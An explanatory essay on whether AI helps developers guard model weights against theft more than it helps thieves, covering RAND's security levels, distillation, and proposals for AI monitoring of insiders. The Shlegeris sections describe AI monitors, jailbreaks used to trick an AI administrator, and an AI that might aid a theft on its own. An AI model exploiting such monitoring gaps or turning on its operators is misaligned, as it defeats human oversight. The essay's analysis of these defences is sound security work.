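# Using AI to secure AI developers against theft of their models

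## What could be stolen from an AI developer, and why it matters who takes it

Using AI to secure AI developers means having AI systems find and fix weaknesses in a developer's software and networks before an intruder can use them to steal its models. An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains frontier models (the most capable models of their time). This use of AI became practical once AI systems could find serious software vulnerabilities faster than people could fix them. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program or its setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read a file without permission. Intruders can use the same AI systems to look for a way in, so it is unclear whether developers will end up better or worse protected.

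Companies mostly treat the theft of trade secrets as a financial problem. The theft of an AI model raises a second worry, that the model will end up with a company, state or group that would develop or deploy it with fewer safeguards than the developer that lost it.

### What a thief would want

The most valuable thing a developer holds is its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) explains their value by comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. It cites estimates that the computing cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting data, talent and know-how. Running a trained model cost less than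 half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write (four tokens make about three words). A thief would pay only this running cost, and the money spent on computing to train GPT-4 would have covered more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These prices date from 2024, when training costs were already rising fast.

Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that developers should also guard their source code, their training data and the insights that make training work better. RAND nonetheless concentrated on weights, partly because a developer has a fair chance of protecting them. A model's design is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many employees need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer never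 had exclusive control of it. Weights are bulky, and few employees need to read the whole file, so a developer can watch for terabytes leaving its network and let staff use the model without letting them copy it. A rival with plenty of computers of its own, though, could well gain more from the training methods, since they would improve every model it trains later, while the weights would give it only one.

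Unpublished findings have recently become another thing that could be stolen from an AI developer. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on one family of encryption methods only days earlier, but a US official cited in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that their models had found weaknesses, according to MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption*. The specifics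 remained secret, and Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed but could not yet share all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

A finding of this sort may fill only a few pages, so size doesn't help protect it the way it helps protect weights. Anyone who copied it would know about a weakness that the rest of the world had not yet had time to repair. The same is true of any list of unrepaired vulnerabilities that a developer's AI has found in other people's software. As the AI gets better at finding them, the list gets longer and intruders have more reason to want it.

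### Theft, leaks and distillation

Models can pass out of a developer's control in several ways, and an AI that finds vulnerabilities bears on them very unequally.

Stealing weights means copying the file against the developer's will. The thief may be an outsider or an insider, a term that in security work covers both people with legitimate access and attackers who have taken over such people's accounts. RAND lists 38 ways a thief could reach the weights, only some of which involve software flaws.

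Model weights can leak without a break-in. In 2023 the weights of Meta's Llama, a model close to the frontier at the time, appeared online. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta had been giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish them anyway. As he understood it, a single person who had the file posted it. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model and arguably a second, of a model from the French developer Mistral. Nevo does not regard the Llama leak as a major security event, and he seems right, because it is weak evidence about whether an intruder could get into a company that was trying hard to keep its weights secret. People did learn from it how easily safeguards can be removed once the weights are out.

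Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. The copier sends a strong model a very large number of requests, collects the answers and trains a weaker model on them. Developers routinely do this to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic expects models copied this way to lack the original's safeguards.

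These figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter and a declared policy interest, since it campaigns for export controls on advanced chips. The US government later took the same position in September 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing China-based companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

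An AI that searches for vulnerabilities can fix one that an intruder would have used to reach the weights. It can do very little about a partner who publishes a file the developer sent him, or a customer who asks the model several million questions through ordinary access and trains another model on the answers. Even with flawless software, a developer could therefore see others obtain much of its model's capability.

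Stolen weights deserve the most attention because the loss is complete and permanent. As long as people use a model on the developer's servers, the developer can read their requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy that runs on somebody else's machines. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the copy's holder can undo that with a little more training, known as fine-tuning. The developer also can't revoke stolen weights the way it would change a stolen password, because the copy runs without any connection to the developer and the holder can duplicate it at will. If the holder publishes the copy, it becomes in effect an open-weight model, which anybody can download and strip of its safeguards. At that point, as RAND observes, guarding particular copies no longer has any value.

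Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model loses its value once better ones appear, and Nevo answered that it depends on the use. In a contest between countries, an old model matters less, although stealing it might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. For someone who wants to do harm, the stolen model stays just as useful, because a model that can help make a weapon today can still help next year.

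### The deployment problem

The concern about less cautious actors goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His *Racing through a minefield* (2022) asks what a company should do when it is close to building extremely powerful AI and cannot tell whether that AI is safe. He assumes that such systems could come to pursue dangerous aims and that tests might fail to reveal this. The company may cause a catastrophe if it hurries, but if it waits, somebody less careful may get there first and cause one. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem. He hopes that careful actors will together stay far enough ahead to stop the others from deploying dangerous systems or to limit the damage.

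On this view, a developer's lead gives it time to be cautious, and theft can wipe out that lead overnight. Suppose a developer has a model that can do most of the work of AI research, and could use it to train a much stronger successor in four months. It decides to spend a year on safety tests first, but a rival copies the weights in the first week. If the rival has enough computers, it can have the successor in the fifth month, while the developer is still testing. The developer would then have given up its lead by waiting, and the successor would still have been built without the year of safety tests.

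If the next step takes far more computing power than the rival owns, the stolen copy will not help it advance much further, and the developer's year of testing keeps most of its value. A thief with modest means could still run the model as it stands. That is enough for the harms that worry Nevo most, such as people using a capable model to develop biological weapons or disrupt power and water supplies. These harms do not depend on Karnofsky's premise about dangerous aims. Nevo recalls that within a month of GPT-4's launch, someone had built an autonomous program on top of it, named it ChaosGPT and given it the goal of destroying humanity. The program failed, but it suggests that people willing to attempt such harm are not hard to find.

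Karnofsky doubted that market incentives would produce enough protection. A company has commercial reasons to keep ordinary hackers out, but much weaker reasons to pay for defences that could stop a determined state.

All this assumes that the developer being protected is the careful party. It may not be, and better security would protect a reckless developer too. Developers race one another, and each has an interest in thinking itself the responsible one. Karnofsky himself warns that a company could easily be biased towards believing that its own systems are safer than other people's and that it should therefore go ahead.

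The usual reply is that theft adds an actor, while the first developer still has its model and whatever faults it had before. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) lists strong security for model weights among the measures that limit how many actors can unilaterally deploy AI in high-risk ways. The reply applies however the first developer behaves. For example, if a careless developer had a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster with its model, and a thief, acting independently, had a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them would cause a disaster would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.9), or 55 per cent. The theft would raise the risk even though the thief was much more careful than the developer.

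The weak point in the reply is the word "independently". A second holder might restrain the first, as rival powers sometimes restrain each other, and a developer that no longer fears theft might use its secure lead to go faster instead of testing more. The reply therefore gives a reason to protect even a developer one distrusts, but no assurance that the developer will use the protection well. That assurance requires outside rules and inspection, which fixing software cannot provide.

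### The life of a vulnerability

Software flaws are the part of the problem that AI affects most directly, and their life cycle is easiest to follow through one example. Suppose a programmer writes a server program that sends text back to whoever submitted it. The sender states how long the text is, and the program doesn't check. Someone who submits one word but claims it is ten thousand characters long will get back the word and whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include a password. Heartbleed, a famous bug in the encryption software OpenSSL, was a flaw of this type.

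The programmer has introduced a vulnerability, which may go unnoticed for years. Eventually somebody finds it by reading the code or feeding the program strange inputs. The finder then has to confirm it on a running copy, because many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless. In this case, for example, another part of the program might check the length. Once the vulnerability is confirmed, the finder reports it, usually privately, to the people responsible for the software. They write a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability, which here might be a line comparing the stated length with the real one. Every organisation that uses the program then has to install the patch, and its copy stays vulnerable until it does.

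An attacker can step in at almost any point, including the first. The SolarWinds attack, which Nevo attributes to a group sponsored by Russian intelligence, began in 2019. The intruders tampered with the system that assembled a software company's products. The company's programmers saw only their own clean code, while 18,000 customers downloaded an update containing a backdoor.

More often the attacker finds the flaw first. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because those responsible for the software don't yet know about it. To use it, the attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. In the example, the exploit is a message with a false length and a way of picking passwords out of the reply. RAND says that capable groups often hold zero-days for years before anyone reports them, and that attackers reportedly exploited Heartbleed for months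 before its disclosure in 2014.

Reporting a flaw creates another risk, because anyone who reads the report can learn how to attack. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that an intruder inside the channels used to report vulnerabilities would receive a continuous stream of new ones. States can get this access by law. He says Chinese regulations require any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report what they find to the government, which passes it on to its own hackers. A reported flaw stays open while the maintainers work on a patch, and for longer if their first patch fixes only part of it.

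Publishing the patch protects those who install it, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can compare the program before and after the change. In the example, a new line that checks a length reveals which length was previously unchecked. Writing an exploit from that hint takes far less work than searching the whole program, and the exploit will work against every organisation that has not yet installed the patch.

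Some computers go years without patches for known flaws. From 2015 to 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware attacked systems through flaws that had become public between 2010 and 2012. The breach of the password-manager company LastPass started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, and a patch for it had been available for more than two years.

The important measure for a defender is the exposure window, the time between the moment attackers can use a vulnerability and the moment the patch is installed. Suppose an attacker has a working exploit on 1 March, the maintainers learn of the flaw on 1 June and publish a patch on 1 July, and an AI developer installs it on 1 August. The developer was exposed for five months, and could have shortened only the last of these itself, by installing the patch sooner. If the attackers had learned of the flaw only by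 studying the patch, the window would have been under a month. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation, as ExecutiveGov reported. If so, the window opens earlier. Whether it also closes earlier depends on how quickly people write and install patches.

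### Five levels of protection

No company can keep out every attacker, so it helps to describe a company's security by which attackers it can keep out. RAND defines its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, this way, and much of the debate about AI developers' security uses them.

| Level | Attacker the level is meant to withstand | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; crude attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
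| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations to which such a state gives precedence |

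The levels are cumulative. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" most of the relevant attacks, while for SL5 RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that the two leading developers are now at or just below SL3.

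RAND based the scale on interviews with about thirty experts and on published cases, and did not test any developer's actual defences. The experts agreed fairly well about the lower levels but hardly at all about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a great power. More importantly here, RAND scored what each class of attacker could do in 2024 and noted that the scores might change substantially. Attackers at SL4 differ from those below them partly because they have a large stock of zero-days. If an AI system can supply a criminal gang with such a stock, the gang moves up the scale, and a developer whose defences were built to withstand gangs drops a level even though those defences are the same as before.

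The same system could also improve the developer's security. In 2022, Karnofsky listed finding and patching security holes among the ways AI might help careful companies, and thought that if this became common practice, hostile AI systems would have fewer holes left to find. That holds if the owner finds and fixes the holes before a thief arrives with an equally good tool. In CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, the Five Eyes agencies predict that the hacking abilities of the most advanced models will become broadly available within the year, despite developers' efforts to restrict them. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, told a conference in September 2026 that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", CyberScoop reported. Whether AI developers can use that time depends on whether an AI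 that finds vulnerabilities helps a system's owner more than a thief, and on which of them benefits first.

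## The view that AI lets developers secure themselves in time

On this view, AI helps developers protect their models more than it helps thieves steal them, and it helps developers sooner. A developer has each new model before anyone else, so it can immediately use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems, fix them, and give the model much of the security work that people have never had time for. Proponents argue that a developer who starts early could make its weights very hard, though not impossible, to steal by the time a theft would be disastrous.

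### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky put the idea forward in 2022, in his work on the deployment problem. He imagines a company called Magma that expects to build world-changing AI within a year and has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. While Magma works on making its systems safe, he wants it to prioritize internal security, both to stop incautious people from stealing its models and to contain the ones it does not yet trust. He adds in a parenthesis that Magma will probably need to use AI more for security as AI advances, but he doesn't explain there how this would work.

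He was more specific about securing everyone else's systems. Once Magma has powerful, trustworthy AI, it could sell or give away tools for finding and patching vulnerabilities, and an international agency might require companies and governments to undergo security audits. He thought AI companies should perhaps already be working on such tools. He also allowed that the plan might fail if attack turns out to be so much easier than defence that dangerous AI does catastrophic damage even when safe AI has several times the resources.

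The proposal looks more plausible given how little protection Karnofsky asks for. He told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, that security is not all-or-nothing. A state might still steal a well-protected model, but it would need more money and more months and run a greater risk of being caught, and by then the developer could have a better model. Wiblin objected that a theft costing a billion dollars would still be cheap for a country like China. Karnofsky replied that people often bungle things that are really hard, and that a few failed attempts might give the developer all the lead it needs. This is a good answer to worries about a race between countries, but a weaker one to worries about weapons, for which an old model is enough.

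### What the developer has and the thief lacks

A developer has the advantage of knowing its own systems. It can give its AI the source code of every program it has written, a map of its network, and a list of accounts and what each can access. An outside intruder has to work most of this out by trial and error, and each attempt may set off an alarm. Suppose a developer runs an internal service that copies model weights from storage to the machines that serve customers, and someone once let a test server connect to it and then forgot. The connection isn't visible from the internet, so an intruder would have to break into the test server to discover it. The developer's AI could find it in the configuration files within an hour and propose closing it. The advantage is smaller for open-source components, whose code anyone can read, and against insiders, who may have seen the network plans.

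The developer also has the newest model first, since it can use a model internally before selling access to it, and developers have recently begun to restrict who may use their best models for hacking. How much this head start helps depends on how far two searches with the same model overlap. Suppose a developer's software contains 100 serious flaws, and a new model finds 80 of them, which the developer fixes. Six months later a thief gets the same model. If the model always finds the same 80 flaws, the thief finds nothing. If each search has an 80 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, regardless of what earlier searches found, the thief will find about 16 of the remaining 20. The developer can guard against this by searching again, since a second search would leave about four flaws and a third about one. But repeated searches won't find the flaws that this model always misses, and a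 better model may find those. The developer therefore has to repeat the searches and fixes with each new generation of model, before a thief has one as good.

Repeated searches for security flaws were expensive when people did them. If a company brings in outside testers every six months, a new flaw goes three months on average before anyone looks for it. An AI could check every code change the day it is made and the rest of the network every week.

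Finding a flaw does little good until someone installs the fix, and an AI developer is better placed to do that than a company that sells software. In the earlier example of an exposure window, the developer spent four of the five months waiting on other people. It does not have to wait when the flaw is in a program it wrote for its own use. Its engineers can write, test and install the patch the same day, and because they do not publish it, attackers cannot study it for hints. The testing is necessary because a faulty patch might halt a training run. For flaws in a cloud provider's software or a chip maker's drivers, the developer has to wait for a patch like any other customer.

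A developer could also replace weak components instead of patching them one flaw at a time. The flaw in the earlier text-echoing program was possible because some programming languages let a program read past the end of its data. In a language such as Rust, which checks the length by default, the program would normally have stopped with an error instead of sending back somebody's password. Companies seldom rewrite software that works, because rewriting takes years of programmers' time and introduces new mistakes. If an AI can do most of the rewriting and testing, rewriting takes less of their time, and a developer can start with the fairly small part of its software that handles weights.

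### Four practices that people cannot afford

All these advantages concern flaws in software. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a different argument in June 2024 in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. He agreed that AI could help to find bugs but said this wasn't his subject. He argued that security professionals already knew of policies that would stop most thefts by insiders, but that companies didn't adopt them because they took too much labour or required somebody to supervise the people doing the monitoring. He concentrated on insiders because most outside attackers begin by taking over an insider's account. He also thought that discussions of how to protect weights in the years of very powerful AI had paid too little attention to the defenders having that AI too.

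One such policy is to review everything that staff do on sensitive machines. Shlegeris imagines an AI that sees each command an employee types, along with its context, before the computer runs it. The AI blocks commands that look very suspicious and alerts a colleague, and it lets slightly odd ones through but marks them for later review. Some companies already require a second person to approve the most dangerous actions, but they cannot do this for everything. If 1,000 employees each typed 200 commands a day and a person took a minute to review each command, the company would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. An AI that read 2,000 tokens per command would process 400 million tokens a day, which would cost less than $2,000 at the price RAND gave for running a model in 2024.

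A clever employee might still write a harmful command that looks innocent. So Shlegeris would have the AI do the sensitive task itself, which he calls trust displacement. A system administrator could no longer type commands on the machines that hold the weights. He would ask an AI administrator, in plain English, to restart a server or free some disk space, and it would write the commands. An attacker who can only describe what he wants would find it much harder to hide something harmful in the details. The company would also have fewer people whose accounts were worth stealing.

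Cheap labour would also help with investigating alerts. Security software already reports unusual events, such as a login at a strange hour or a large transfer between two machines that rarely communicate, but Shlegeris sees the time it takes to find out why each one happened as a bottleneck. If the AI reviewer in the example wrongly flagged one command in a thousand, it would produce 200 false alarms a day. Investigating them at half an hour each would occupy a dozen people. An AI could read the relevant code and records for each alarm and pass on the few it could not explain.

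The remaining practice is to give each person and program only the permissions that the work requires. For example, a script that measures how well a model answers test questions only needs to load the weights, read the questions and record the scores. But such a script usually has all the permissions of the engineer who starts it, so if she can read every weights file and connect to the internet, the script can too. An intruder who has taken over her account could add a line to the script that sends the weights to a server abroad.

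With fine-grained permissions, the script can read only one weights file and one file of questions, and it can write only to one folder, up to a few megabytes. It can't open network connections or start other programs. The intruder's extra line now fails, and the operating system records the refusal, which the AI that investigates alerts can then look into. The intruder can't hide the weights in the results folder either, because they take up terabytes. These protections work only if the engineer's account can't change the permissions, since otherwise the intruder would change them first.

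Real scripts need much more than this, including software libraries, temporary files and access to the chips. The first draft of the rules will forbid something the script needs, and the script will crash. Somebody then has to work out what the rules blocked and why, add a line and try again. Shlegeris mentions a hundred lines of permissions for a single script. SELinux, a set of security tools for the Linux operating system, can already express rules this detailed, but he says almost nobody outside the military uses it because it is so annoying to set up. Companies that use such a tool tend to choose AppArmor, which is easier and generally thought less secure.

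An AI could work through this loop of crashes and corrections very quickly. But it would have to decide what to allow based on a description of the script's purpose. If it allowed whatever the script last tried to do, it would also allow the intruder's connection.

Shlegeris is confident that, with a powerful AI that understood its network, a developer should be able to drastically cut the risk of insiders stealing large amounts of data. This holds better for weights than for training methods, which an employee can memorize. He is "very unsure" whether the four practices would radically reduce security risk overall. He argues only that SL5, the top of RAND's scale, could plausibly become easy to reach if developers make security a priority.

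### Operation Patchlight

A developer that had done all this would still run Linux and hundreds of other open-source programs that strangers maintain. It could search them for flaws and patch its own copies, but its suppliers use the same programs and might not patch theirs. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, set out the public-policy version of the hopeful view in *Operation Patchlight* (2025), starting from this shared software. He cites an assessment that 70 per cent of commercially used code derives from open-source libraries, and he calls open-source security a classic market failure. A criminal who finds a flaw may make millions from one attack, while the benefit of repairing the flaw is spread over so many users that each leaves the work to the others.

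Under the "Fix" part of Brundage's plan, the US government would get AI companies to give maintainers of important open-source software early access to each new generation of models, free or at low cost. In return, it might offer the companies faster approval for data-centre sites. Many maintainers lack the money to use even a free model, so the government and philanthropists would also pay non-profit organisations to run large AI searches for vulnerabilities, write patches and have people check them. He proposes $100 million for the rest of 2025, $300 million for 2026 and $1 billion for 2027. Alpha-Omega, an existing programme of this kind, had until then worked with a few million dollars.

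"Empower" is meant to help organisations install patches, which they often don't do. According to a figure Brundage cites, American hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment. He wants another $1 billion in grants for tools that would give every administrator of a hospital or power station an always-available AI assistant. The assistant would suggest how to fit a new patch into the local system and what to change if the patch broke something. The grants bring the plan's direct cost to $2.4 billion over three years. AI companies would also provide at least $1 billion a year in free or discounted use of their models for five years. This would cost them much less than $1 billion a year, because they sell this use at a profit. Brundage warns that without "Empower", AI that finds vulnerabilities could just lengthen the list of known flaws that nobody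 has fixed.

The plan is meant for American infrastructure, and AI developers would benefit only as users of the same code. Project Glasswing is a later, private version of one part of the plan. Its members, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, maintain critical infrastructure or software that the world depends on. Brundage expects the plan to shut out low-end attackers first. He relies on further efforts to shut out the most capable ones, such as The Great Refactor, a companion proposal to have AI rewrite old code in safer languages. AI developers would therefore get protection from criminals first and protection from states later, if at all.

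### What has to be true

The practices Shlegeris describes give an AI a lot of power over a company's machines, so they work only if the company can trust it. He sets aside the possibility that the AI would help with a theft on its own initiative. Even then, a human insider may try to trick it with a jailbreak, a piece of text written to make a model ignore its instructions. An AI administrator that has taken over the access of fifty people is a tempting target, since anyone who tricks it gains all of that access.

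Shlegeris regards jailbreaks as a crucial problem but thinks a spy inside a company would be badly placed to use them. A jailbreak that works one time in a hundred is nearly useless to him unless he can keep trying after a failure without losing his job. The spy could practise on public models at home, or have a foreign intelligence service do it for him, which weakens the point, especially if the public models resemble the company's monitoring model. The company can also withhold from the AI any text whose wording the suspect could choose. For instance, the AI may need only the times, sizes and destinations of transfers to investigate an odd pattern of network traffic.

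Most of the uses of AI for security that Karnofsky describes come after Magma has a powerful system that it can trust. But the weights of a powerful system are worth stealing as soon as they exist, which may be well before anyone knows whether to trust it. Until then, the developer has to rely on older and weaker models or accept some risk from the new one.

The view also depends on managers wanting security enough to put up with the inconvenience. In 2024 Shlegeris wrote that AI developers weren't planning measures like his, though he thought outside pressure might move them. At least one has since set a goal close to his first practice. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) said it would build central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027 and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. Building the records is a large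 part of the job, because an AI can review only what the company has logged. If the company logs the commands people type in one program but they can do the same things from another, the AI will miss a good deal.

Using AI to find and repair vulnerabilities was a less certain part of Anthropic's published plans. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in February 2026 the company listed several ambitious security projects it might take up. One was a first assessment of how well AI could already discover vulnerabilities, patch them automatically and detect unusual activity. By April the company had chosen two others: a small-scale trial of working under extreme security and a way to verify which model had produced a given output. This shows that work on AI tools had to compete with other good ideas for the same people, but not that Anthropic neglected such tools in its daily security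 work.

The shortage of people is also the best reason to think that AI would make a difference. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that when he asked a security professional to look out for recruits, the man laughed, because everybody asked him that and all the good people already had excellent jobs. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 essay, Karnofsky worries that Anthropic, where he now works, may have concentrated on a few prominent measures to protect weights and underinvested in "unsexy" security, the many small improvements that make a company safer in general. Shlegeris would give an AI small, numerous and tedious tasks like these.

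The hopeful writers differ most in their assumptions about time. Shlegeris thought developers might be able to introduce his practices quickly once powerful AI was available, at least where a company had already invested in tools for managing permissions, as Google and Amazon have. Karnofsky said in 2023 that nobody can simply add security to an existing company, because the culture and habits take years to build. Both may be right about different things, since an AI can write permissions for ten thousand scripts in a week, but engineers who have always had free access to the weights still have to accept losing it, and in a competitive industry they can threaten to leave.

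Karnofsky has also become less hopeful about stopping the most capable attackers, and says in the 2026 essay that he now has a better sense of how hard it is to protect weights from them. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach capabilities that its old safety policy implied it must protect from state-backed theft. He saw no plausible way to reach that level of protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has an interest in concluding that it should not have to stop. But his judgement counts against his own earlier proposal, and he had spent more than a year working on the company's safety policy. His judgement does not rule out AI protecting a developer against criminal gangs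 and ordinary insiders within those two years.

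## The view that attackers gain first

Some security experts agree that AI can find and repair a great many flaws, but still expect it to help thieves before it helps owners. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) writes that the present situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. Thieves can have this advantage even if their AI is only about as good as the owners', because breaking in is in several ways easier than keeping people out.

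### What makes the attacker's job easier

A defender has to close every route an attacker could use. If a developer's AI finds 99 of the 100 ways into a server, a thief can still use the one it missed. In *Offense at Scale*, the security company Irregular adds that most defences have relied on attackers being scarce. Few people had the skill and time for a sophisticated attack, so most targets never faced one. Once AI does the skilled and time-consuming parts of the work, many more of them may.

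This advantage is easy to overstate. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists it as a strength of attackers, but also lists as a strength of defenders the fact that an attacker must get through every layer of defence. A thief who breaks into a web server still has to reach the weights. If he has to pass four barriers and each stops nine attempts in ten, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and a fifth such barrier would offset a tenfold increase in attempts. But this calculation holds only if the barriers fail independently, and a stolen administrator account may get him past three of them at once.

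Attackers can also act sooner than defenders, because they can use an exploit the day it works, while defenders still have to write, test and install a patch. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a case, followed by Google's threat researchers, in which an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that somebody attempted an attack using PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in the web programming language PHP, four days before the official patch came out. Google has also found an AI tool designed to write exploits from published patches, according to Laurente-Ticong's *Google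 Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (2026).

Many computers never get the patch. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) that much old software, such as the programs inside internet-connected cameras, has no security team to update it, and that some of it cannot be updated. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They think such neglect was often a reasonable gamble because there were too few skilled attackers to target everyone. Known flaws and slow patching remain central to attacks on companies, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), so an attacker with AI may not have to discover new flaws and can instead have it try old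 ones on many machines.

Attackers can also tolerate failure. If an exploit works one time in twenty, a criminal who tries it on twenty companies has a 64 per cent chance of getting into at least one. But a patch that crashed one machine in twenty would be a disaster for a hospital or a bank. So defenders test their patches and ask people to approve them, and an AI that writes patches faster doesn't remove the need for either.

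### Finding flaws and fixing them

The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader claim in *The Coming Hackastrophe*, written a few weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. He says people have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, but companies were in too much of a hurry to do it. Their programs are full of holes and have been protected only by the work it takes to find them. AI can now do that work. It can also patch holes, but computer security experts have told Hanson that in an insecure system, finding and using a hole is much easier than patching it.

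Hanson repeats this claim from someone else and doesn't explain it. Schneier is also unsure that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because a patch often requires a broader understanding of the program and more testing. In the earlier example of a program that sends text back to its sender, the attacker only needs to know that a false length will return a password. Whoever repairs the program has to be sure that no other part of it has the same flaw and that honest users can still send long messages.

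*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models attack and repair software in five environments that were not public, so the models could not rely on published exploits and fixes. The models scored higher on repair than on attack in two environments and lower in three, so Hanson's experts are at best right more often than not. In 92 of 524 tests of repairs that had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked. The tests weren't independent, so this doesn't establish a general failure rate of 18 per cent, but it suggests that checking a repair only against the known attack is a poor way to find out whether it works.

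In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), Schneier argues that developers can't build a model that repairs software but cannot attack it, because both tasks use the same knowledge. A model that understands why a missing length check is dangerous also understands how to exploit it, just as doctors who learn to treat poisonings also learn how to poison. Developers can train their models to refuse attackers, but he expects this to fail in the long run. Having models report malicious requests might give defenders a few more months, but anyone can run an open-weight model without either safeguard.

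This is a good argument that attackers will get the ability, but not that they will get it first or benefit from it more than defenders do. Schneier himself expects AI that fixes code to benefit collective security enormously.

### When the advantage might pass to defenders

All three writers think the attackers' advantage could eventually shrink, though they are vague about when. Hanson expects that within a few years most software will become easy to hack, and that it will stay that way for perhaps a few years, until companies have used AI to rewrite their programs more securely. That would take time, partly because AI has so little secure software to learn from, and meanwhile people may have to make do with fewer and simpler programs. A reader of Hanson's essay objected that AI can also monitor network traffic and block intrusions before the code is repaired, a possibility Hanson doesn't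 discuss.

Rescorla is less sure of the eventual outcome. He expects attackers with similar tools to find the same vulnerabilities as defenders and use them before patches are in place. Maintainers already report receiving duplicate reports of flaws from researchers using AI. He cites an argument from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that software has a finite number of defects and that AI will eventually let people remove them. He accepts that this may happen one day. As an alternative, he suggests having AI rewrite old programs in safer languages. His example is Bun, a program for running JavaScript, whose developers used an Anthropic model to move it to Rust in less than two weeks. But there are fewer examples of moving from C and C++, the older languages that cause much of the trouble, and engineers cannot properly review so much new code. He considers it an open question whether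 large rewrites are practical and secure.

Schneier's answer has changed over time. With Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, he wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) that the balance had long favoured attackers and that AI threatened to tip it completely. They speculated that defenders might catch up as researchers got better tools and companies routinely searched for vulnerabilities. AI would then start to repair flaws before software reached its users, and finally organisations would patch the programs they run without waiting for the vendor. By April 2026 he thought new software would favour the defender and attackers would concentrate on old software that nobody could reliably patch. In July he predicted only more volatility.

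### How the balance shifts as effort grows

None of these forecasts explains why an early advantage should reverse, but *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) offers an explanation. It concludes that when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding vulnerabilities, the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later. In its model, better AI has the same effect as more effort because it lets both sides find more vulnerabilities.

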